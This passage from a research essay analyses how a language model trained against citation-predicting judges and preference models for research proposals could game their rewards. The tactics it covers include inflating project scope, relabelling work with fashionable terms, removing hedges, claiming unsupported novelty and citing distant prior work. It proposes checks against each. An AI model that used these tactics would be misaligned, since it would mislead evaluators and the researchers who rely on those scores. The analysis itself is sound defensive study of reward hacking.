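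A citation-trained model would most likely inflate breadth and claimed importance, especially in abstracts, which have little room for a work plan. A panel-trained model would probably inflate them less, and might start to reduce them once plans became visibly unrealistic.

### A six-week project in three steps

Suppose a researcher has six weeks and one GPU, which gives her 30 working days and 6 × 7 × 24 = 1,008 GPU-hours. She wants to know whether a model estimates tumour sizes more accurately when it receives the radiologist's notes along with the scan. She plans to train the model five times with the notes and five times without, because results vary between runs. Each run takes 30 GPU-hours, so the ten runs take 300.

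A grader checks a proposal against ten rubric items and finds that it satisfies five. A generator then revises the proposal three times, satisfying one more item each time. The first revision adds a second hospital to show that the result holds elsewhere, the second adds two more model designs to compare alternatives, and the third adds two shortened versions of the notes to examine how the effect varies.

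| Version of the plan | Training runs | GPU-hours | Working days | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 300 | 20 | 0.5 |
| With a second hospital | 20 | 600 | 26 | 0.6 |
| With two more model designs | 60 | 1,800 | 34 | 0.7 |
| With two shortened versions of the notes | 120 | 3,600 | 39 | 0.8 |
| **Available** | | **1,008** | **30** | |

Each addition is defensible, and a reviewer of the finished paper might well ask for it. Adding the second hospital leaves four days to spare. The extra model designs push the project to nearly twice the available GPU time, and the final version would run for 150 days on the GPU.

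Each rubric item a proposal satisfies adds 0.1 to its score, but the training runs multiply, because the researcher has to train every design at every hospital with every version of the notes. The short phrase "two hospitals, three model designs and four input conditions" requires 24 training runs, and a grader that doesn't do the multiplication will read it as thoroughness.

### Checks that count the cost

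A developer can start by giving the generator and the grader the same fixed budget. Otherwise, the feasibility rating depends on whether the grader assumes one student or a large laboratory. Gu and colleagues' grader rates feasibility from 0 to 4 with no stated budget, and each lost point subtracts 0.25 from the reward. A component that lowers feasibility by one point therefore still raises the reward if it adds more than 0.25 to the preference score and the other penalties stay the same. For comparison, training raised average preference scores by between 0.57 and 1.13. A plan that already rates 0 can keep growing with no further feasibility penalty.

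The grader's penalties clearly helped as a group. When Gu and colleagues removed them, the language model whose preferences the generator had learned preferred ideas from the version with the penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons. But they removed the penalties for feasibility, faithfulness, novelty, significance and coherence all at once, so the effect of the feasibility penalty alone is unknown.

If the prompt gives only a budget, a generator could write that everything will fit into six weeks. An itemised work plan makes that claim checkable. The generator lists the number of runs, the GPU-hours per run and the days of labour for each component, and a program adds them up and rejects any plan over the limit. The generator could still understate these figures. If it listed 8 GPU-hours per run instead of 30, the largest version of the tumour study would total only 960 GPU-hours and would pass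 on computing time. The developer should therefore take the GPU-hours per run from records of similar work.

Another approach is to give the extras no credit. The generator names the minimum publishable result, the smallest finding worth reporting if everything else failed, and the judge scores only that. For the tumour study, this is the comparison at the first hospital, so all four versions would earn the same score. A generator might declare the whole plan to be the minimum, so this rule also needs a budget. The rule is also unfair to projects that are useful only when complete, such as a catalogue meant to cover every known variant of a gene.

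The developer could also penalise components that no stated hypothesis needs. A grader would delete each component in turn and check whether the rest of the plan could still test every hypothesis. If the only hypothesis is that the notes reduce errors at one hospital, the extra model designs are unnecessary. The generator could get around this by inventing a hypothesis for each surplus component, so the developer has to limit the number of hypotheses or count the work each one adds. The penalty could also remove too much. With one run per input instead of five, the researcher could still compare the two inputs, but she couldn't tell a real difference from chance variation. The grader therefore has to check whether the remaining plan could test every hypothesis reliably.

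The most direct check is to ask someone who would do the work how likely they are to finish on time. The forecaster should know the methods well. Boudreau and colleagues found that the evaluators whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant evaluators did, and they think close experts notice more problems. If a forecaster gives the four versions of the tumour study chances of 90%, 70%, 10% and 1%, multiplying these by the rubric scores gives 0.45, 0.42, 0.07 and 0.008, so the original plan now ranks first.

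People can't make such forecasts for every proposal in training. A developer could ask for them on a random sample. Another option is to train a second model to imitate the forecasters, but the generator might learn to exploit that model too.

### The cost is a bias towards small, safe projects

Any of these checks can end up favoring inexpensive, low-risk projects. Multiplying the score by the chance of completion penalizes risky projects especially heavily when the score cannot exceed 1, as with a win rate or a share of rubric items. A project with a 10% chance of completion can then earn at most 0.1, even if its success would be worth a hundred ordinary studies.

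The Good Science Project, which argues for changes in US science funding, has collected examples of the harm such caution can do. Leroy Hood recalls that his applications to the National Institutes of Health for an automated DNA sequencer received some of the agency's worst scores ever, partly because people thought the machine was impossible. It later made the Human Genome Project possible. In 1980, the same agency funded the other aims in Mario Capecchi's application, but its reviewers were "unequivocally negative" about gene targeting. He put almost all his effort into gene targeting anyway, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. A check that removed the least promising aim from his application would have removed gene targeting. But these stories are famous because the projects succeeded, so we can't tell from them how often reviewers are right to call something impossible.

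Averaging reviewers' scores may add to the caution. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader note in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that funders typically do this, although novel ideas are less likely to receive consistently high scores. A developer could keep the individual scores and reward proposals that a few reviewers love. This would help only if reviewers disagree more about novel proposals, and Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of scores for them.

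Forecasting only whether the experiments will finish and give a clear answer, whatever that answer is, would remove some of the bias. The generator would then lose reward for a plan that would run out of GPU time, but not for a hypothesis that may be false. This wouldn't have saved Hood's sequencer, since the doubt was whether anyone could build it. For projects like that, a developer could follow *On the pitfalls of peer review* and weigh the risk of failure against the resources requested, so that a long shot can still win if it needs little. Varying the budget between prompts would also help, because a generator that only plans for six weeks and one GPU gets no practice planning larger projects.

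## Would it favour fashionable topics and terms?

A proposal can be fashionable in what it studies or only in the words it uses. In the tumour study, a model estimates tumour sizes from scans and a radiologist's notes. A generator could change the research by proposing a team of AI agents that plans cancer treatment instead, because more researchers now work on agents. Or it could keep every scan and measurement and retitle the study "Multimodal agentic reasoning for precision oncology". The new title would be a surface feature because the research stays the same.

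The model can accurately be called "multimodal" because it combines images with text, but "agentic" is false because it takes no actions of its own. Since a label can be partly accurate in this way, a developer has to check each fashionable term separately.

### Why citations reward popular topics

Because Tong and colleagues matched papers by subfield and date, their judge can't improve its accuracy by favouring fields that cite heavily. But topics within a subfield still differ greatly in popularity. In one printed pair from late July 2025, one paper introduces a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training language models and the other a way to synthesise training data for them. The 30-billion-parameter judge correctly picks the algorithm. Its reasoning covers "Topic and Relevance" and "Citation Momentum", and describes reinforcement learning for language models as "currently a very active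 area". In another pair, it correctly prefers a report on the language model Kimi k1.5 to a paper, posted a day later, on a formally verified learning method, calling the first topic "trending" and the second a niche.

When more people work on a topic, more later papers could cite a new paper on it. A judge that ignored popularity would predict citations less accurately, so training would teach it to take popularity into account.

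The judge's stated reasons are weak evidence of what decided its verdicts, because training rewards only the final answer. In a third pair, the judge describes the object detector YOLOv11 as "highly trending" and then picks the other paper, although the YOLOv11 paper was the right answer.

A test on online attention is more informative. Tong and colleagues labelled 599 pairs by Altmetric score, which counts mentions in places such as social media and the news. Training on citations raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on these pairs from 70.5% to 82.6%. But strong results attract both citations and online attention, so the gain may not come from a preference for fashionable topics.

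Training still improved the judge's accuracy on the topic control, which paired papers on similar subjects. This shows that the judge learned more than which broad subjects are popular, but it could still favour fashions within a subject. The paired papers needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 between their embeddings, where 1 is the maximum, and the median was 0.749. Two papers that close could still use different methods, one of them much more popular. The embeddings also come from titles and abstracts, so they reflect wording as well as content. Two papers that describe nearly the same research in different terms might therefore fall below the threshold, and such pairs are needed to test whether the judge favours fashionable terms.

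The prompt lets the generator depart from the seed paper's scenario and introduce "entirely new problems and approaches". For a seed paper on financial reasoning, the untrained model proposed a system that detects missing data and requests it. The trained model proposed MarketFlow, which keeps learning from live market data. Gemini 3 Pro praised MarketFlow's "trending, scalable methodologies", and GLM-5 praised its "alignment with current research trends".

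Another published example suggests that a proposal can also lose favour because its idea is too common. The untrained model proposed a team of specialised agents, and the trained model proposed an agent that learns to use new tools. Gemini 3 Pro preferred the trained model's proposal, partly because the other felt like "an incremental improvement on existing multi-agent patterns". A few chosen examples can't show which tendency is stronger.

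### The habits a generator starts with

Language models already favour certain kinds of ideas before anyone trains them on citations. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications* and identified four to eight earlier papers that probably inspired each one. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of these earlier papers and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the human and machine ideas, including its own, into seven categories of motivating gap and seven categories of method.

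| Measure | Published papers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Diversity of motivations | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Diversity of methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

Diversity here is normalised entropy,

H = −(Σ p_c log p_c) / log 7

where p_c is the share of ideas in category c. It equals 1 when all seven categories are equally common and 0 when every idea falls into one.

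The models also returned to the same technical concepts. Chen and colleagues compared human ideas with those of two models, so if people and each model used a concept equally often, the models would account for two thirds of its occurrences. The models accounted for 95.0% of the occurrences of multi-omics integration (combining several kinds of molecular data), 93.1% for diffusion policies (a way to control robots) and 90.2% for in-context learning (learning from examples in a prompt). Replacing a specific part of an existing method was the main operation in 9.13% of human ideas but only 0.92% of the models' ideas.

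The concentration was worse when models reasoned before answering. The share of ideas motivated by connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Tong and colleagues' generator also reasons before answering.

The set-up probably explains some of the difference. Each model was given several papers and told to find gaps across them, which encourages connections between them. Chen and colleagues report that rewording the prompt had little effect, but a generator given a single seed paper might make fewer such connections. The human ideas also come only from papers that passed peer review, and none of the models had been trained on a reward for research ideas.

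Combining two methods changes the research, but a proposal can add "connecting two literatures" as a motivation without changing the experiment. Training could therefore make this framing more common while the experiments stay the same. About half of a model's ideas already use it, so most groups of eight would include some ideas with the framing and some without, which is the variation group-relative training needs.

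### Did preference training cause "delve"?

The vocabulary of published papers can change because their topics change or because their style does. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, compared how often words appeared in biomedical abstracts with projections from earlier years. "Ebola" appeared in 9.9 times as many abstracts as expected in 2015, "zika" in 40.4 times as many in 2017, and "delves" in 28 times as many in 2024. They sorted the words with unusual growth into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate". Almost all of these words were content words in the Covid years and style words in 2024. Kobak and colleagues attribute the 2024 increase in style words to language models.

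This sorting can't identify relabelling by itself. "Agentic" would be a content word whether a study uses agents or merely claims to.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether training on human preferences causes the overuse of style words. They had a small Llama base model and its post-trained version, whose training included preferences, continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the post-trained one, and forms of "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Other stages of post-training could have contributed to these increases, so Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer such words.

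They built 30 pairs of abstracts from the same keywords, matched for length, with many of these words in one version and few in the other. They left out notorious words such as "delve" because readers might have recognised them. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded nearly half the participants, mainly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

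Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their evidence is weaker than that. Their main test treats the ratings as independent, although each remaining participant supplied about 19. Their regression, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, estimates the preference at 0.524 with a z-value of 33.2. That z-value compares 0.524 with zero, but an even split would be 0.5. The standard error is 0.524/33.2, or about 0.016, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a difference that chance could easily produce.

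The preference also reversed when the wordier version contained "nuanced". Participants chose that version 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards and suggest that the word may have stuck out. If so, a preference for a word could disappear once training has made it conspicuous.

A preference of this size could still matter if it is real. A preference model that learned it exactly would score the favoured version higher by log(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. By the earlier rule for features that are present or absent, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 could multiply the odds of that version by exp(0.96), or about 2.6. With β = 0.02, the factor would be about 120.

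A judge trained on citations might instead discourage these words. Kobak and colleagues estimated that language models had processed at least 6% of 2024 abstracts in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, compared with at least 24% in the journal *Sensors*. If the vocabulary is similarly rare in highly cited arXiv papers, the judge would learn to penalise it. This signal may fade as the vocabulary spreads, because words that appear in both papers of most pairs no longer help predict which paper is cited more. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that the share of biomedical abstracts written with such help rose from 31% in 2024 to 68% in December 2025.

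### Jargon and fashion can pull in opposite directions

Fashionable terms and specialist jargon may look equally technical to an outsider, but far more people recognise and search for the fashionable terms. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a guide for researchers, recommends using a field's most common terminology because it makes papers easier to find, and reports that papers whose abstracts use common terms tend to be cited more. A generator trained on citations might therefore avoid "neoplastic lesion volumetry" and favour "multimodal". A developer who counted all technical words together could see no change in the total while fashionable terms replaced jargon.

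*Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* compared features of abstracts with citations across disciplines and found that following half of the usual writing advice, including the advice to be brief and clear, was associated with fewer citations. Veresoglou and Agathokleous, in *On the makeup of high-impact reviews in ecology*, also found links between wording and citations, but they warn that the wording may not be the cause. Native English speakers, for example, might favour certain conventions and receive more citations for other reasons. A preference model would still learn the correlation, and a generator would copy the conventions even if they had no effect on citations.

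### Testing the label and the topic separately

The most direct test is to replace fashionable terms with literal descriptions, leave the plan unchanged, and rescore the proposal. For example, "Multimodal agentic reasoning for precision oncology" would become "Estimating tumour size from scans and written notes". If the score falls, the preference model was rewarding the fashionable terms. The change in length could also affect the score, so the developer should rephrase some ordinary terms with the same change in length for comparison.

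The replacement must keep the information in the original. MarketFlow uses "a lightweight online GRPO variant", and replacing that phrase with "reinforcement learning" would hide which algorithm the project needs. The developer could fairly write instead that the system learns from live data by comparing several answers to the same prompt. As with equations, the developer can also reverse the test by adding "agentic" to a proposal without agents.

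A developer can test a judge on papers from years with different fashions to find out whether it has learned lasting standards or the tastes of one period. Tong and colleagues tested theirs on 904 pairs from 2025, later than any of the training papers. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 64.7% to 80.9%, so what it learned carried over to the following year. But many fashions last longer than a year, so the judge could still have learned some of them.

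Older papers cover a wider range of fashions, but the judge evaluates them with hindsight. The prompt gives the date as 10 December 2025 even for a paper from 2010. When the larger judge chose a 2015 paper on quantum algorithms, its reasons included the field's "explosive growth since 2015". For a 2018 paper on the software library Open3D, it cited more than 10,000 citations as of 2025, a figure that must have come from its training data or been fabricated.

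A better version of this test would use terms that rose and later fell out of use, which the method of Kobak and colleagues can help to find. If papers containing such a term won 55% of their pairs but the judge picked them 70% of the time, the judge would be overrating the term by 15 percentage points. To limit hindsight, the developer would train the judge only on papers and citation counts from before the term declined. The underlying language model may still have been trained on later papers, so the test cannot fully rule out hindsight.

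During training, the developer can also compare word frequencies at each checkpoint with those of the starting generator. Kobak and colleagues use both the ratio and the difference between two frequencies, because each can miss changes that the other catches. A rise from 0.1% to 1% of proposals is tenfold but adds less than one percentage point, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds ten points but has a ratio of only 1.2. Detecting rare terms requires large samples. A term in 0.1% of proposals would probably not appear in a sample of 200, but it would appear about 32 times in the 32,000 ideas from one pass through Tong and colleagues' seed papers. The comparison should include every word, since a fixed list goes out of date. Holzwarth and colleagues note that some writers now deliberately avoid the words people associate with language models.

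Topics need a separate measure. Suppose 60% of a generator's ideas concern one of seven topics, and the others share the rest equally. The normalised entropy is about 0.71. If training moves that 60% to a more fashionable topic, the entropy stays at 0.71. Chen and colleagues also use the total variation distance, which would reveal the change:

TVD = ½ Σ |p_c − q_c|

The distance between the topic shares before and after training is 0.53, meaning that 53% of the ideas would have to change topic to restore the original mix. The developer should use the same seed papers for each measurement, because different seeds would change the topics on their own.

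### When the popular topic is the right one

Researchers often crowd into a topic for good reasons. The word "zika" surged in 2017 abstracts after an epidemic, and a judge would have been wrong to penalise those papers for following the crowd. Popular topics can also offer shared data, better tools and more people to build on a result.

Separating topic from label answers much of this objection. A Zika proposal in literal wording is still about Zika, so it keeps any credit it deserves for its subject and loses only the bonus for its vocabulary. But the separation is less useful when the label has real effects. If a common term in the title helps more people find a paper, the version that uses it may collect more citations, and a judge that prefers that version is predicting citations correctly. A developer who wants better research would still want to remove that preference.

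The distinction also doesn't settle how much a topic's popularity should count. Suppose solving problem A is worth 100 and solving problem B is worth 50, and each team has an independent 20% chance of solving the problem it chooses. The first team on A adds an expected 20, and the first team on B adds 10. A fifth team on A matters only if the other four fail, so it adds 20 × 0.8⁴, or about 8.2, which is less than the 10 it would add as the first team on B.

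A judge that compares two proposals at a time has no information about how many other teams have already chosen a problem. It could prefer the same problem in every comparison, for sound reasons and without being swayed by fashionable words, and still train a generator that proposes that problem to every team.

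## Would it claim novelty it cannot support?

Being new, claiming to be new and sounding certain are separate properties of a proposal. If nobody has tested whether a radiologist's notes help a model measure tumours, a study that tests this is new even if the proposal never says so. Adding "the first study of its kind" claims novelty, and that claim may be false. Changing "we will test whether the notes reduce errors" to "the notes will reduce errors" makes the proposal sound more certain without claiming novelty.

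Whether a proposal is new depends on work outside its text. If another team publishes the same study tomorrow, the proposal will no longer be new, but a preference model that reads only the proposal will give it the same score. The model may recognise earlier work from its training data or detect that an idea is routine. When the earlier work is too recent or too obscure for that, the model can assess novelty only from the wording, which the generator controls.

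### Promotional words and funding

Scientists' writing has become more promotional over the decades. *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts* (Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte, 2015) found that positive words such as "novel" and "unprecedented" became almost nine times as frequent between the late 1970s and 2014, while negative words became about 2.6 times as frequent. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) examined 901,717 abstracts of projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health and identified 139 adjectives that a writer could usually delete or replace with a neutral word without losing information. Between 1985 and 2020, 130 of these became more common. "Novel" gained the most uses per million words, and adjectives about novelty as a group became roughly three times as common.

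Both results are trends, and neither shows that the words helped anyone. Millar and colleagues had no data on rejected applications, which may have been just as promotional. The NIH also tells applicants that reviewers will score "innovation", so some of them may have claimed novelty because the application called for it.

In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted the same 139 promotional words in 13,520 applications, including rejected ones, to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. One more promotional word per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after allowing for the applicant's publications, earlier grants and other factors. A smaller sample of applications to the NIH and the US National Science Foundation showed a similar pattern.

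That effect is smaller than it sounds, because one more promotional word per hundred would roughly double the average. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found similar odds in biomedical applications to two of the same funders. At the foundation, promotional words made up 1.02% of funded applications and 0.98% of rejected ones, a difference of about one word in an application of average length. The standard deviation was about 0.4 percentage points, so an increase of one standard deviation raises the odds by roughly 17%. For an application with the average 17.4% chance of funding, that would raise the chance to about 19.7%.

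The words may not have caused even this difference, because applicants with strong preliminary results have better grounds to call their approach "robust". The researchers could control for publication records but not for the quality of the idea. Only 11 of the 139 words concern novelty, and the others include "rigorous", "international" and "skilled".

Promotional applications scored higher on Peng and colleagues' measure of novelty, which was how unusually an application combined journals in its reference list. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that promotional language reflects real innovation, which then attracts funding. But the novelty score had no significant association with funding, so novelty of this kind probably doesn't explain why the promotional applications succeeded.

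Peng and colleagues also replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, such as "revolutionary" with "different". A language model then rated 92% of the NIH applications as less positive in tone. This confirms only that the words sound positive, which is why they were on the list. No reviewer read the altered versions, so the experiment didn't test whether the words help win grants.

A preference model trained on these funding decisions could still learn the association. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a reward equal to the log-odds of funding, the shift formula gives an increase in promotional words of about 1.5 standard deviations, from 1% to 1.6% of the text. A judge trained on citations might learn a similar association, since *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* reports it in its title. The generator would then add promotional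 words without the preliminary results that may have justified them.

### Language models penalise caution

Experiments on language-model judges can change a paper's wording without changing the research. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Six language models then reviewed each version separately.

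| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21.0% of papers scored above the acceptance threshold only in the confident version, and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

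Most of this gap is a penalty for hedging. The original papers had 1.5 hedges (words such as "may" or "appears") per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. The cautious versions scored below the originals with all six reviewers, while the confident versions scored significantly above them with only two. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested hedges and emphatic words separately, using three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores with all three, but removing emphatic words had a significant effect only with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

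Two other experiments found the same asymmetry. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), cautious versions lost points, while neutral and bold versions scored about the same as the originals. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) reports that the effects of novelty framing came mainly from penalties for modest claims.

Some of the penalty may be fair, since "the notes may reduce errors" is a weaker claim than "the notes reduce errors". In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study, the cautious versions also scored lower on an automatic check of factual consistency (0.895) than the confident ones (0.965), so the rewriting may have altered some content. But the results of a proposed study don't exist yet, so the hedged sentence is usually the accurate one.

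Training against such a judge would therefore probably remove hedges before it added boasts, so a developer who only counted words like "groundbreaking" could miss the change.

Preference models have shown a similar bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high and low confidence scores to the same answers, and every preference model tested favoured the high scores, though to different degrees. Those models are now old, and a numerical confidence score is a cruder signal than the phrasing of a proposal.

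The evidence on explicit novelty claims is larger but less direct. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) searched 99,245 abstracts from the UK's 2021 research assessment for 282 phrases such as "the first attempt". About 17.5% contained at least one, and ChatGPT scored these abstracts 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. In health and life sciences, the difference was 0.116 points for originality and only 0.002 for rigour. ChatGPT may have scored the abstracts higher because of the claims themselves, or the papers may have been more original. Kousha and Thelwall couldn't separate these explanations, partly because the assessors had deleted their scores for individual articles.

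### Human readers can't see novelty in the text either

The best-known evidence that language models produce novel ideas is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). They recruited over 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review human and model ideas blind. They standardised the style of both sets so that the writing would not reveal the source. Reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

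This was a careful comparison for its time, though it covered one system and seven topics, all related to language models. Standardising the style removes many cues, but a claim that "existing methods cannot do this" is part of the content and could survive the standardisation. The reviewers rated how novel an idea seemed to them, and a reviewer who doesn't know an earlier paper will rate a copy of it as new. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) later found that human ideas scored higher on many measures once experts had carried them out.

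Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models, rather than rate the documents' novelty. The experts found that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased an earlier method step for step or borrowed significantly from one. None of the 12 acknowledged the source, and plagiarism detectors didn't catch them. With only 50 documents, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 37%, and higher if the experts missed some sources.

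Training could make this kind of reuse more common. A reworded version of a highly cited method keeps many of the qualities that got the original cited. A judge trained to predict citations would reward those qualities again unless it detected the source.

### Asking a model whether an idea is new

A developer might add a grader that scores novelty directly. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six language models in this role. They asked the models which of two ideas was more novel. One idea came from an ICLR 2026 paper that reviewers had praised for originality. The other either came from a paper whose originality reviewers had disputed or was generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

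Small changes to the question had large effects. In one prompt, the task was to identify which of two ideas reviewers at a top conference had found novel and which they had not. On pairs with a generated idea, leaving out the reviewers changed GPT-5.4's verdict 55.8% of the time and cut its accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%.

The accuracy figure assumes that the generated ideas were less novel than the praised ones. One expert checked 30 pairs, most of which were chosen because a strong judge had got them wrong, and agreed with the assumption in every case. The instability doesn't depend on that assumption, since two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker generator, changing the prompt moved the stronger one's share of wins by up to 29 points. A reported gain in novelty after training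 could therefore come from the choice of prompt.

### Deleting the claim

The developer can delete novelty claims before the preference model scores the proposal. For example, "In the first study of its kind, we will re-measure 500 scans" becomes "We will re-measure 500 scans". If the developer does this to all eight proposals in a group, the claims can't affect their ranking. As with equations and fashionable terms, any drop in a proposal's score shows how much the claims had raised it.

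Kousha and Thelwall's 282 phrases are a possible starting list, but they include only common three-word sequences, and a generator could shift to other phrases. It could also imply novelty by calling the problem "long overlooked" or by describing earlier methods as worse than they are. Rewriting the whole proposal in neutral language would catch more of these cases. Deleting phrases can also remove information, because "the first scan" and "novel coronavirus" don't claim that the research is new. Hedges need even more care, since deleting "may" turns a hypothesis into a promised result.

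### Naming the closest earlier work

After the claim is removed, the developer still needs to know whether the idea is new. The developer can require the generator to name the closest earlier work and state exactly how the proposal differs. For the tumour study, the closest work might be a paper in which a model used scans and notes to detect tumours, and the difference would be that the new study measures their size. This gives a checker something specific to look up, which "first of its kind" does not.

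The easiest way for the generator to fake novelty is to present a distantly related paper as the closest prior work. If it proposed measuring tumours from scans and clinical notes, it could cite a study that used scans alone and omit one that had already used both. It could also misdescribe the closest paper, or rely on a trivial difference, such as being the first to run the study at a particular hospital.

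An independent literature search can catch the first trick. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that extracts a paper's task and claimed contributions, searches for related work, compares each contribution with the full text of the papers it finds, and writes a report with quotations as evidence. The full-text comparison should also help catch misdescribed papers. A developer could subtract reward whenever the search found a paper much closer to the proposal than the one the generator named. Trivial differences are harder to catch because someone has to decide whether the difference could change the result.

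The search should start from the plan as well as the proposal's own terms and references. *NoveltyScope* (2026) points out that papers with different terminology may describe a similar mechanism. A search based only on the proposal's terms and references could therefore miss a known method that the generator has renamed.

It is unclear how much such systems miss. *OpenNovelty* describes a system that was run on more than 500 ICLR 2026 submissions. Its preliminary analysis suggests that the system can find close work that authors overlooked, but doesn't show how often the system overlooks close work itself. *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that other researchers could not yet reproduce *OpenNovelty* because its code relied on an unreleased private service.

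Search results also don't guarantee a better verdict. When Sternlicht and colleagues gave their judges five related abstracts, accuracy rose by at most 16 points, and only for some models. They also built a judge on GPT-5.6 Sol that could run unlimited searches. Its average F1 for novel and non-novel ideas was 0.78, 11 points behind a much cheaper setup with Claude Opus 4.6.

Their examples show judges both underrating and overrating novelty. One judge agreed with reviewers that combining two concepts was original, then dismissed the idea after reading separate papers on each concept. Another correctly described an idea as a combination of known parts, then called it novel because the retrieved papers contained nothing like it. A generator could exploit the second error by proposing ideas for which the search returns poor matches.

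### When the search finds nothing

Suppose that in both a popular field and an obscure one, 30% of proposals repeat earlier work. A literature search catches 90% of the repeats in the popular field but only 50% in the obscure one, where many papers are old, in other languages or missing from the database. In the popular field, 73% pass the search, and about 4% of those are repeats. In the obscure field, 85% pass, and about 18% of those are repeats. A generator that can choose its field would earn more reward in the obscure one, although its ideas there are no more original.

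A generator can also score lower for being honest about obscure work, because naming a little-known predecessor gives the checker a reason to mark the idea down even if its search would have missed that work.

The developer can estimate how often the search misses earlier work in each field by rewording published papers as proposals and checking whether the search finds the originals. In fields where it often fails, "nothing found" should count as unknown instead of novel, and an expert could check a sample of the proposals with that result.

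### Asking for a probability

The generator could also state the probability p that similar work already exists. After the search, let y be 1 if the checker finds such work and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score then penalises the generator by

(p − y)²

If the generator states a probability p of finding similar work and the true chance is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is smallest when the generator states the true chance, p = q. The checker should then find similar work for about one in five proposals with a stated probability of 20%.

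Some evidence suggests that this kind of reward helps. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small models mainly on mathematics problems and found that rewarding only correct answers generally left them more overconfident than Brier-type rewards did. However, those problems have known answers, while the label here depends on what the search finds. In the obscure field above, the best-scoring answer for a typical proposal would be 15%, the chance that the search finds a repeat, even though the chance that one exists is 30%.

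A generator could also get a perfect Brier score by copying famous methods and stating a probability of 100%, so the developer should use this score alongside a novelty check.

The preference model shouldn't see the stated probability at all. Suppose it favours proposals that sound new and adds c × (1 − p) to the reward. The best answer then falls from q to

p = q − c/2

With q = 0.3 and c = 0.4, the generator would learn to state 10% when the true chance is 30%.

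## How can evaluators measure how much of the reward comes from style?

Evaluators can delete an equation or replace a fashionable term to make a counterfactual pair, two versions of one proposal that differ in a single surface feature. If the preference model scores them differently, the difference comes from the feature itself rather than from better research that accompanies it.

### Scoring one proposal in two styles

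The test has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of proposals and have a language model rewrite each one so that only the target feature changes.
2. Check the content. Someone who doesn't know which version is the original lists the question, data, methods and sample sizes in each, and the evaluator discards pairs whose lists differ.
3. Score both versions with the preference model.
4. Average the differences in score and convert the result to a win rate.

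For a preference model that gives each text a score s, the usual conversion is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Some judges, such as the one from Tong and colleagues, only pick a winner from each pair. With these judges, the evaluator shows each pair in both orders and counts the wins.

To test whether fashionable labels raise the reward, an evaluator could take 100 plainly worded proposals and have a language model add labels such as "agentic" to each. If the originals score 1.0 on average and the rewritten versions score 1.5, the difference corresponds to a 62% win rate for the rewritten versions, so the labels appear to help a lot.

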